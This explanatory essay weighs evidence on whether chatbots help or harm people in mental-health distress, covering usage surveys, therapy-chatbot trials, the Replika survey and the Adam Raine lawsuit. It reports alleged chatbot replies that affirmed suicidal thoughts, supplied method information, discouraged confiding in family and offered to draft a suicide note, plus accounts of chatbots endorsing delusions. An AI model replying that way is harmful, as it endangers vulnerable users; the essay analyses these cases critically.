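# Weighing lives helped against lives harmed by mental-health conversations with chatbots

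## What is the net-benefit defense of chatbots?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose. Their makers did not build them as a treatment, but many people talk to them about loneliness, panic, grief or wanting to die. A smaller group, therapeutic chatbots, were designed and tested to deliver a mental-health intervention. The public argument is mostly about general-purpose chatbots. Since 2023, news reports have linked suicides and breakdowns to conversations with them, and some families have sued.

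The net-benefit defense is the common claim that a chatbot's harm to some users is justified or excused because the chatbot helps more people than it harms. The factual part of this claim is about how many people the chatbot helps and harms. The moral part is that a good enough total justifies the harm, meaning the company was right to accept it, or at least excuses it, meaning the company does not deserve the blame. Someone can accept the factual part and reject the moral part. Moving from the first to the second requires aggregation, which means adding up benefits and harms to different people to reach one overall judgment.

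### How many people confide in chatbots

Both sides of the argument cite the same estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI published only the percentage. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) bases its headline figure on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

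OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its system flags some people wrongly. If a detector wrongly flagged even one in every thousand users who have no suicidal thoughts, it would produce about 10 false alarms per 10,000 users, while the whole published estimate is only 15 per 10,000. The detector will also miss people who never say anything explicit.

Even a perfect count would not show whether the conversations helped or harmed anyone. Suicidal ideation means thinking about or planning one's own death, and most people who experience it do not die by suicide. The estimated 1.2 million people seem to have disclosed such thoughts or plans to a chatbot. Dawn nevertheless presented the estimate as a sign of how far AI can worsen mental health.

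The user base has since grown to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026. The equivalent figure would now be 1.8 million people a week if those are weekly users and the share has not changed in a year, but both assumptions are guesses.

Most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort are not suicidal, and for them the evidence comes from surveys. RAND surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Among them, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That share equates to about 8.2 million young people nationwide. Almost the same share, 19.8%, reported counseling from a mental-health professional. About 92% of the chatbot users found the advice somewhat or very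 helpful, though the researchers caution that this may reflect how much chatbots flatter people. Of these users, 63% had told nobody that they were asking chatbots for this kind of help.

AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to consult a chatbot. This complicates the usual picture of users with nowhere else to go. It also matters for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, or with a safer version of it. Some users would otherwise have talked to no one, while others were already seeing a doctor.

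Figures for adults vary with the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the share for the youngest group. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, which began the day after Pew's survey closed, found that 16% of adults had used AI tools for mental-health information or advice in the past year, a broader category. The highest figures come from a study reported in November in Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026). Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought such help from it, as had almost half of the users in severe psychological distress. These percentages are higher because the study excludes people who do not use AI.

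### Who makes the defense

The fullest version of the net-benefit defense comes from Jess Miers, an assistant professor of law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* calls chatbots "first aid for people experiencing mental health issues". Miers and Yeh write that nearly half of Americans with a known mental-health condition never seek help, some out of shame, some because treatment could end their careers (in aviation, for example), and some because they fear that calling a crisis line will bring the police. They argue that a chatbot is available at any hour and that people can be frank with it without burdening anyone. They grant that people in acute crisis need crisis lines and traditional care. They end by asking lawmakers to weigh the good chatbots do, including the lives they "may even save", before restricting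 them.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology-policy site Techdirt, discusses their article and makes the comparison more bluntly. In Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, he complains that lawmakers rarely consider that the technology "might actually be helping more people than it's hurting". Taken literally, this compares only the number of people helped and hurt, so a thousand people cheered up on a bad evening would outweigh one who dies. Few defenders would want to rely on that comparison, which is why they depend so heavily on testimony about lives saved.

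Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker and associate professor at the University of Denver who specializes in helping suicidal people, gathers some of the many such accounts in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). A woman whose partner had died by suicide wrote to her that ChatGPT let her say openly that she was suicidal without someone calling the police. Another woman told the Boston Globe, "It has literally saved my life. How could I stop using it?" An anonymous software engineer described getting through her days three minutes at a time, using a phone alarm to mark each interval, until she showed ChatGPT the note she had written for her family. It responded to her reasons for dying one by one, drawing on their earlier conversations. She is still alive and wonders how many similar cases never make the news.

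Freedenthal believes the people she has spoken to, but she notes that anecdotes are not research and that one viral story of ChatGPT saving a man from a heart attack was a hoax. The numerical evidence is thinner than the repeated citations suggest. Miers and Yeh cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. Masnick cites the same 30 people, but cautions that the data are a few years old and self-reported. Freedenthal mentions a study in which 3% of participants volunteered that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is very probably the Replika survey too, since 30 in 1,000 is 3%.

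Some of Masnick's readers were unconvinced. One replied under the article that a physical product with this record would be taken off the shelves at once, however useful some people found it. Another pointed to toys that companies withdrew after a single child died. Neither disputed that chatbots help some people, but both objected to the moral half of the defense.

The wider public also doubts the factual half of the defense. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults about people who use chatbots for support with particular troubles. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were more negative about loneliness than any other age group,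 with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt and 23% more to help. These are opinions about other people's experience, and around three in ten respondents were unsure. Still, a defender cannot assume that everyone already accepts the benefit.

### What Altman said to Musk

Chatbot companies have more to gain from the net-benefit defense than anyone, so it matters whether they make it. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, wrote "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" and shared a post alleging that ChatGPT had caused nine deaths, five of them suicides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered within hours. According to NDTV (2026), he called the cases "tragic and complicated", said that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and that "some of them may be in very fragile mental states", and said it was difficult to balance protecting those people with keeping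 the tool useful to everyone. He also said that apparently more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driving system made by Musk's car company, Tesla.

None of this is the net-benefit defense. Altman did not claim in the exchange that ChatGPT had saved any lives, let alone that it had prevented more deaths than it had caused. He pointed to scale, which supports a different argument based on the base rate, or how often an outcome occurs in a population regardless of what the chatbot does. Among a billion people, some will die by suicide in any week, so a list of deaths among users cannot by itself show that the product caused them. That argument would hold even if ChatGPT had never helped anybody. Altman came closer to the net-benefit defense when he spoke about balance, because he considered the interests of fragile users alongside those of other users, but he said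 only that OpenAI would keep trying to get the balance right.

Musk came closer to this defense when he defended his cars by calling Autopilot a safety improvement. That claim answers a report of deaths only if Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* sets a different standard. It states that the company's top priority is that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". A company has to meet that standard in each conversation, however many other users it has helped.

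### A clinician on both sides

Freedenthal writes that the number of people discussing suicide with chatbots "horrifies" her and also gives her hope. She is hopeful because so many people with suicidal thoughts tell no one, and a great many are willing to tell a chatbot. Her horror comes from chats disclosed in lawsuits. By her count in December 2025, eleven suicides had been publicly linked to chatbot use since March 2023, and eight families had sued OpenAI over a suicide or a mental-health crisis. She insists on saying "linked to" rather than "caused by". The dangers she lists include replies that encourage a person to act on suicidal thoughts, discourage confiding in other people, or feed a delusion.

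She will not say whether chatbots do more good than harm, because nobody knows what proportion of these users they help, hurt, or both. She quotes the psychiatrist Allen Frances, who thinks suicidal patients should not use chatbots at all. He could be right even if chatbots do good on the whole, because a product can benefit most of its users and still be wrong for one identifiable group.

She would rather people talk to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided its makers can train it not to enable or encourage suicide. She notes that roughly one in ten Americans who die by suicide saw a mental-health professional in the week before, and that those deaths do not by themselves show that the professional did anything wrong. She applies the same caution to chatbots, but says this "doesn't let OpenAI and other companies off the hook" if a product is reckless or negligent.

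### Three questions under one defense

Those conditions separate questions that the phrase "net benefit" combines. A dispute over a death or breakdown linked to a chatbot may concern whether the company should offer the product at all, whether a particular design or reply was acceptable, or whether an injured person should receive compensation.

An invented case shows how much the answers to these three questions can differ. Imagine that 100,000 people turn to a chatbot in a bad month and that someone knows exactly how it affected them, which never happens in reality. It leaves 5,000 of them better off than they would have been without it and 50 worse off. Dana is one of the 50. She has not slept for four nights and believes her neighbors are sending her messages through the radio. The chatbot confirms the belief and advises her to avoid her sister, who wants her to see a doctor. Dana ends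 up in the hospital and loses her job. The company had already tested a version that would have urged her to see a doctor and comforted everyone else just as well, but it kept the old one because people spent longer talking to it.

Even if the company was right to offer a chatbot, the benefit to the 5,000 people it helped doesn't justify the reply Dana got, because the safer version would have helped all of them too. Offering the chatbot should be judged against having no chatbot, but the reply should be judged against what the safer version would have said. On that second comparison, the company accepted harm to Dana's health in exchange for longer sessions.

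OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to ChatGPT reduced by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of the company's own standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This doesn't prove that OpenAI could have made the change earlier, but a person harmed by the older version can now compare it with the updated one, not only with having no chatbot.

If no safer version had existed and nobody could have foreseen the danger, the design might have been acceptable, but Dana would still have lost her wages. Either she would bear that loss alone or the company would cover it out of what it earns from the people it helped. A large total benefit is, if anything, a reason to think the company can afford to pay. A court would not necessarily order it to, however. To win a negligence claim, Dana would have to show, among other things, that the company owed her a duty of care, which is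 a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure her. The number of other people who felt better does not determine whether the company owed her that duty.

Miers and Yeh address the compensation question by asking policymakers to consider shielding chatbot companies from some liability. They do not base this proposal on chatbots' net benefit alone. Like Masnick, they link the two by predicting that companies afraid of lawsuits will make their chatbots blunter and less helpful. That prediction could be false even if chatbots do a great deal of good.

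## What evidence is there that chatbots help people in distress?

ChatGPT may well have saved the life of the engineer who showed it her note, but nobody can observe what she would have done without it. The same is true of every story like hers. Researchers usually address this problem with a randomized trial, in which they assign people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else, then compare the two groups. The result is an average effect for people like those who enrolled, relative to whatever the other group received. Most disputes about chatbot trials concern who enrolled or what the other group received.

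### The Therabot trial

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, was the first therapy chatbot running on generative AI to be tested in a trial, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The trial was published in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, writes each reply from scratch, whereas most older therapy chatbots follow a script.

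In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot users got daily reminders to talk to it for four weeks, then could keep using it without reminders for another four. They sent 260 messages each on average and spent about six hours in conversation.

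The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks the average score had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks it had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. People who were only waiting improved about half as much as people who had the chatbot. Depression often eases with time, and people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst. Dartmouth publicized an average fall of 51% in depression symptoms, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. Therabot's own effect is the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points. A study with no comparison group, such as the one in which Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Slingshot AI's chatbot,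 cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the improvement people would have had without it.

To compare trials, researchers divide such a gap by how widely people's scores vary to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists Therabot's effect on depression as about 0.85. Dividing the 3.5-point gap by the spread of the score changes, about 6 points, gives about 0.6. Either would be a respectable result for four weeks of treatment. The effects on anxiety and worries about weight were also large at four weeks.

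However, trained staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants when something went wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent roughly 26,000 messages, so the staff made only about one correction for every 2,000. But the 15 safety interventions were in a group of only 106 people, and if any of them averted something serious, the staff deserve part of the credit. The result may not hold for a product whose replies no clinician reads.

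The chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group, complained in MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* that Therabot's developer had run the trial and that the comparison group had done nothing. Participants also knew whether they had Therabot or were on a waiting list, and people with a new tool, a daily reminder and some hope of feeling better may improve from the attention alone. Heinz and colleagues themselves recommend comparing Therabot with another active treatment.

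### When the other group gets a workbook

A larger trial made that kind of comparison with a different therapeutic chatbot, Limbic Care. The app teaches cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 American adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores and were not in therapy. They gave 322 the app and 218 a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises.

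The researchers, who had developed the app, expected it to reduce symptoms more than the workbook and to be safer. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups. The researchers also asked participants each week about new physical or mental problems and found no difference between the groups. Users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions had a larger drop in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

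The trial had no untreated group, so it can't rule out that both tools helped. But for people with moderate symptoms, the conversation seems to have added little to the written material. This weakens the net-benefit defense, because a workbook can't give the kind of reply Dana got. People engaged more with the chatbot in this trial but got no more relief from it. A defender could still plausibly argue that a workbook would help fewer people outside a trial because they would rarely open it.

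*The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that put a chatbot to a harder test by comparing it with human therapy. The participants were 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones. Some had daily support from a chatbot named Friend, and the others had three hour-long sessions a week with a psychologist. Anxiety fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that saw psychologists. Hardly anyone can get three hours of therapy a week, especially in a war, so the trial is better evidence that chatbots cannot yet match intensive therapy than that their users are giving up better care.

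### Trials of ChatGPT and GPT-4

People in distress mostly confide in general-purpose chatbots, which researchers have tested far less than therapeutic ones. The most direct evidence comes from Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They enrolled 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analyzed the 147 who properly completed the first questionnaire. For three weeks, 44 of them had sessions with ChatMind, a therapeutic chatbot, and 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 received nothing and agreed not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

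PHQ-9 scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than in the group that received nothing. The effect sizes were 0.47 and 0.44, and the trial did not detect a difference between the two chatbots. Kuta and colleagues note that these effects are similar to those of psychotherapy for depression, but that both are below about 3.3 points, the smallest difference that researchers commonly treat as meaningful to patients. Therabot's 3.5 points would be just above that threshold. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life.

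The ChatGPT result is fragile. The researchers had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment in advance, and they did not adjust it for the number of comparisons they ran. More than a third of participants never filled in the final questionnaire, and those who liked AI at the outset were more likely to stay in the study, so the answers may overrepresent enthusiasts. The researchers recorded no adverse events, but seeing none among 60 ChatGPT users is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

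The instructions given to a general-purpose model may matter a good deal. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a smaller pilot, divided 60 Afghan women among a waiting list, standard GPT-4, and GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more among the women who used the instructed version than in either of the other groups. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 20 women, and it fits poorly with the Kuta trial, where ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as the therapeutic chatbot. If the result holds up, a company could make the same model more helpful by changing its instructions, and any claim that "ChatGPT helps people" would be about one version of the product.

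### What the trials add up to

The largest recent meta-analysis on this question, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), averaged the results of 29 trials of CBT chatbots with 5,686 participants. The average effect on depression was 0.55 at the end of treatment and 0.32 at later follow-up. For anxiety, it was 0.26 at the end of treatment, with no clear effect at follow-up.

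The effects behind these averages vary widely. Gong and colleagues estimate that the true effect on depression in a new setting could be anywhere from a very large benefit to a slight worsening. They rate the certainty of their findings as low or very low, largely because the trials had a high risk of bias and inconsistent results. The findings are also weak evidence about ChatGPT, because 16 of the 29 trials tested chatbots that follow preset rules.

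For generative chatbots alone, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 trials and found an average effect of 0.30 across all the problems measured, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.59. For depression alone, the effect was 0.49. They judged none of the trials to be at low risk of bias, and found signs that trials with clearly positive results were more likely to be published. Some of the trials also tested uses very different from comforting someone in despair, such as explaining an operation to patients or helping nervous students practice English.

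Other recent estimates are similar. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* puts the effect on depression at 0.40 and finds no effect on anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarizes an analysis of 18 trials that found effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. The size of the effect is uncertain, but all of these averages suggest some short-term relief from depression. The evidence for anxiety is weaker.

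Critics often add that waiting lists inflate the results, but this claim rests more on general reasoning, and on single trials like the one with the workbook, than on the combined data. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of this problem, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with something much duller, such as minimal education, and may misjudge its effect as a result. If waiting lists were the main source of inflated results, trials that used them or gave the other group nothing should show the biggest benefits. Gong and colleagues found no such pattern for depression. The average effect was 0.49 in those trials and 0.60 in trials with a more active comparison, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference either. These findings don't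 rule out inflation from waiting lists, because the trials differ in many other ways and Gong and colleagues count ordinary care as an active comparison.

### Why a lower depression score is not a life saved

Even if the effect on depression is real and about as large as these averages suggest, it cannot be converted into a number of lives saved, because only one of the PHQ-9's nine questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Someone who begins to sleep, eat and concentrate better can score three or four points lower without changing their answer to that question.

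Researchers also tend to exclude the people whose lives are most at risk. McFadyen and colleagues turned away anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. The study tracked depression with an eight-question version of the same questionnaire, which leaves out the suicide question. Its software flagged five of the 125 participants for possible self-harm, but clinicians who read the conversations found no suicidal thoughts in any of them.

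These exclusions are hard to object to, because nobody should test an unproven product on people in danger without good safeguards. But they mean that a clean safety record from such a study comes from people who were already unlikely to be in danger. Many studies do not report on safety at all, including 13 of the 14 that Im and Woo reviewed.

The trials are also short. The Therabot trial lasted eight weeks, the Limbic Care trial six and the ChatGPT trial three. Only one of the 29 trials that Gong and colleagues gathered followed people for six months. Suicide is too rare for trials of a few hundred people to detect whether chatbots increase or reduce it.

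The people in these trials also differ from the public. Most users of a general-purpose chatbot have no mental disorder, and a treatment has less to relieve in people who are already fairly well. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app with an AI chatbot, among people not selected for mental illness. When the researchers asked what using it had been like, 58% spontaneously described better overall well-being, but the app had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. These findings suggest some caution about the satisfied users in surveys like RAND's, because people can honestly report that a conversation did them good even if it didn't reduce the symptoms a doctor would treat.

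People also use self-help programs much less in ordinary life than in trials, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out. Therabot's users got daily reminders, and the participants in the ChatGPT trial got two emails a week. None of these trials measured the effect of opening ChatGPT once, late at night.

### The thirty Replika users

The trials give no number of lives saved, so defenders of chatbots take one from a 2024 Replika survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, which Miers, Yeh and Masnick all cite. The survey had 1,006 respondents, all students, and 30 of them credited Replika with stopping them from attempting suicide. In their review, Zhang and colleagues report that all the respondents were adults and that three-quarters lived in the United States.

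If this is the survey behind Freedenthal's 3%, the 30 respondents volunteered that they felt Replika had saved them. That makes it less likely that a leading question put the idea into their heads, but it also means that others may have felt the same without mentioning it, so 30 could be an undercount.

A person who credits Replika with stopping a suicide attempt may be wrong, because they may not know how close the attempt was or what else would have prevented it. A friend might have called that evening, or the impulse might have passed, as it often does. Zhang and colleagues rated the survey's overall risk of bias as serious, in part because other influences could explain the answers. They left it out of their meta-analysis because it lacked the data they needed to calculate an effect.

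The choice of respondents also biases the results. A survey of an app's users reaches people who are alive and willing to answer questions about it. Someone who deleted Replika because it had made their distress worse is much less likely to be included, and someone who died cannot be. The survey could therefore record rescues far more easily than the worst outcomes, so it cannot be used to weigh one against the other.

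The 3% rate can't hold for chatbot users in general. Across ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, it would mean 36 million people saved, dozens of times the number who die by suicide worldwide in a year. The estimate is too high partly because students who seek out an artificial companion are not typical of people who use a chatbot for homework or recipes. It is also too high because most people survive a suicide attempt, so even 30 prevented attempts would mean fewer than 30 prevented deaths.

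Replika's makers also designed it to be a friend, and people form a different relationship with it than with a program they use mainly for work, such as ChatGPT. The 30 accounts are still good evidence that some people sincerely believe a chatbot kept them alive, and a good reason to study the question properly. But they can't be used to estimate how many lives Replika saved, and they are even weaker evidence about ChatGPT.

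### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

A more recent study, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), collected more detailed written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental-health crisis. The researchers recruited participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. They defined a crisis as an acute emotional state that overwhelmed the person's usual ways of coping, with or without suicidal ideation. Each person described the most memorable occasion, including what they had hoped for, what other help they had considered and what they did afterward.

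Some respondents had turned to chatbots because they could not reach a professional, and others because they were afraid of burdening the people around them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, which is also about people with suicidal ideation, among other mental-health concerns, takes its title from the same fear. This supports Miers and Yeh's point about frankness and suggests that some of these people would otherwise have told nobody.

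Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental-health experts, who considered contact with another person essential in a crisis. The researchers combine the two views by treating the decision to open a chatbot as a sign that the person is willing to seek help. They say a good reply reduces any intention to do harm and leaves the person readier to take a constructive step, ideally toward other people. They consider merely displaying a telephone number a poor substitute, citing research that crisis lines reduce the immediate danger for callers but that few people call when a website shows them the number out of context.

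Like the Replika survey, these accounts could come only from people who survived. The respondents were also reading a mental-health charity's website or newsletter, so they may have been more inclined to seek help than most people in a crisis. The researchers asked about the most memorable occasion, so the answers cannot show what usually happens. The accounts are much better evidence of why people turn to chatbots than of how often chatbots help them.

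Researchers can test whether a chatbot leads people to human help. Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial with 60 participants in which 93% of the chatbot group entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of the waiting list. If that result held for people in a crisis, it would be a more persuasive benefit than an improvement of a few points on a questionnaire, because it would mean that chatbots bring people into care instead of replacing it. But if the two groups were equal in size, the difference was only about seven people.

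## What evidence is there that chatbots harm people in distress?

The trials of chatbots were too small and too short to detect rare harm, and many excluded the people most at risk. A trial designed to find such harm would be unethical, because it would give suicidal people a chatbot that might make them worse. The evidence therefore comes from lawsuits, reports that people send to a support group, tests with simulated users and large surveys.

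### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish, and by late fall he was telling it that he felt numb after his grandmother and his dog had died. O'Brien (2025), in *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*, reports that Matthew Raine described a homework helper that "gradually turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach".

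The family alleges that ChatGPT affirmed Adam's darkest thoughts, gave him information about suicide methods and isolated him from people who could have helped. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, it allegedly asked him not to. Five days before he died, he said he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that this did not mean he owed them his survival, and offered to draft a suicide note.

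Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it would include any replies urging him to call a suicide hotline. The more important figure is the 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems flagged as being about self-harm. If that count is right, the software detected signs of danger and the conversations continued anyway.

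OpenAI responded in court in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers called the death a tragedy but said the full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause it. They said ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". They also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he reached out to in his last weeks had ignored him. TechSpot adds that, by OpenAI's account, he had also told it he was taking more of a medication that worsened his depression.

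OpenAI also blamed the way Adam used ChatGPT. It argued that he needed a parent's consent to use it and should not have bypassed its protections (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). Its filing also blamed other people's failure "to respond to his obvious signs of distress" (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

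The argument about terms of use concerns who is to blame for Adam's death and has little to do with what caused it. If ChatGPT's replies contributed, they did so whether or not he was allowed to use it. Whether the argument helps OpenAI legally is a separate matter.

The two accounts of what happened in the chats conflict less than they appear to, because a chatbot can direct a boy to help a hundred times and still discourage him on other nights from telling his family. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family's excerpts are selective, but counting only the good replies is also selective. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

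### Why one suicide is so hard to explain

ChatGPT caused Adam's death, in the ordinary sense, if he would have lived without it or with a safer version of it. The record of the weeks before his suicide is unusually detailed, but it contains only what he and ChatGPT wrote, so it can't show how he would have spent those nights otherwise.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't explain his death by themselves either. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a background paper for a workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that nobody can predict with any certainty who will die by suicide. It quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center and estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. So even if Adam was already at high risk before he opened ChatGPT, he was still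 very likely to survive.

The same estimate complicates his parents' case, because nobody knows what makes the difference for those three or four. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a person can move toward a crisis and back again within a single conversation. A sleepless night or a quarrel might matter as much as anything a chatbot writes. But an earlier illness can work together with a harmful reply, and may be the reason the reply had any effect, so evidence of either doesn't count against the other.

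The family also argues that an earlier version of ChatGPT was safer. Raine and Raine allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users a space to "feel heard and understood" and stay in the conversation. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations" instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That timing fits the family's explanation, but it would also fit if his depression deepened for other reasons and he turned to the chatbot more and more.

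A flat refusal might not have been safer. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot may harm people in crisis by cutting them off. A better comparison would be a version that kept talking to Adam but never discussed methods and kept steering him toward his parents. That version seems unlikely to have made anything worse, so the case that the alleged replies were unacceptable is much stronger than the case that he would be alive without them.

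Other families have brought similar claims. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court combined some of them into one proceeding. OpenAI asks people there to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, alleging various wrongs. More lawsuits mean that more people believe OpenAI has wronged them, but they don't make it easier to determine what caused a particular death.

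### What 185 reports of harm can show

If a chatbot can harm someone in the way Adam's parents describe, other people should have similar stories. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 such accounts, which people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. From 237 responses, the researchers removed duplicates and any that were empty or lacked detail, leaving 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians recorded what each account described, and a third clinician settled their disagreements.

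The clinicians found signs of delusions, meaning firmly held false beliefs, in 102 of the accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed what the person believed. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, appeared in 58 accounts and beliefs about persecution in 35. More than half of all the accounts described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and about a sixth described losing a job. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four reported that the person affected had died by suicide.

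Morrin and colleagues say these figures cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and people filled in the form because they had harm to report. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts, but it is also the most popular chatbot. The clinicians agreed only moderately about which accounts described delusions, since it is often hard to tell from a few lines written months later how firmly someone held a belief. The head of the support group co-wrote the study, and two other co-authors receive funding from OpenAI for unrelated research.

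The form's questions may also have shaped the results. People writing about someone else had to say whether that person had called the AI conscious or alive, and whether that person had withdrawn from real relationships. These two questions match the most common belief and the most common outcome in the study. The share of accounts reporting isolation was 54 percentage points higher among accounts about someone else than among first-hand ones.

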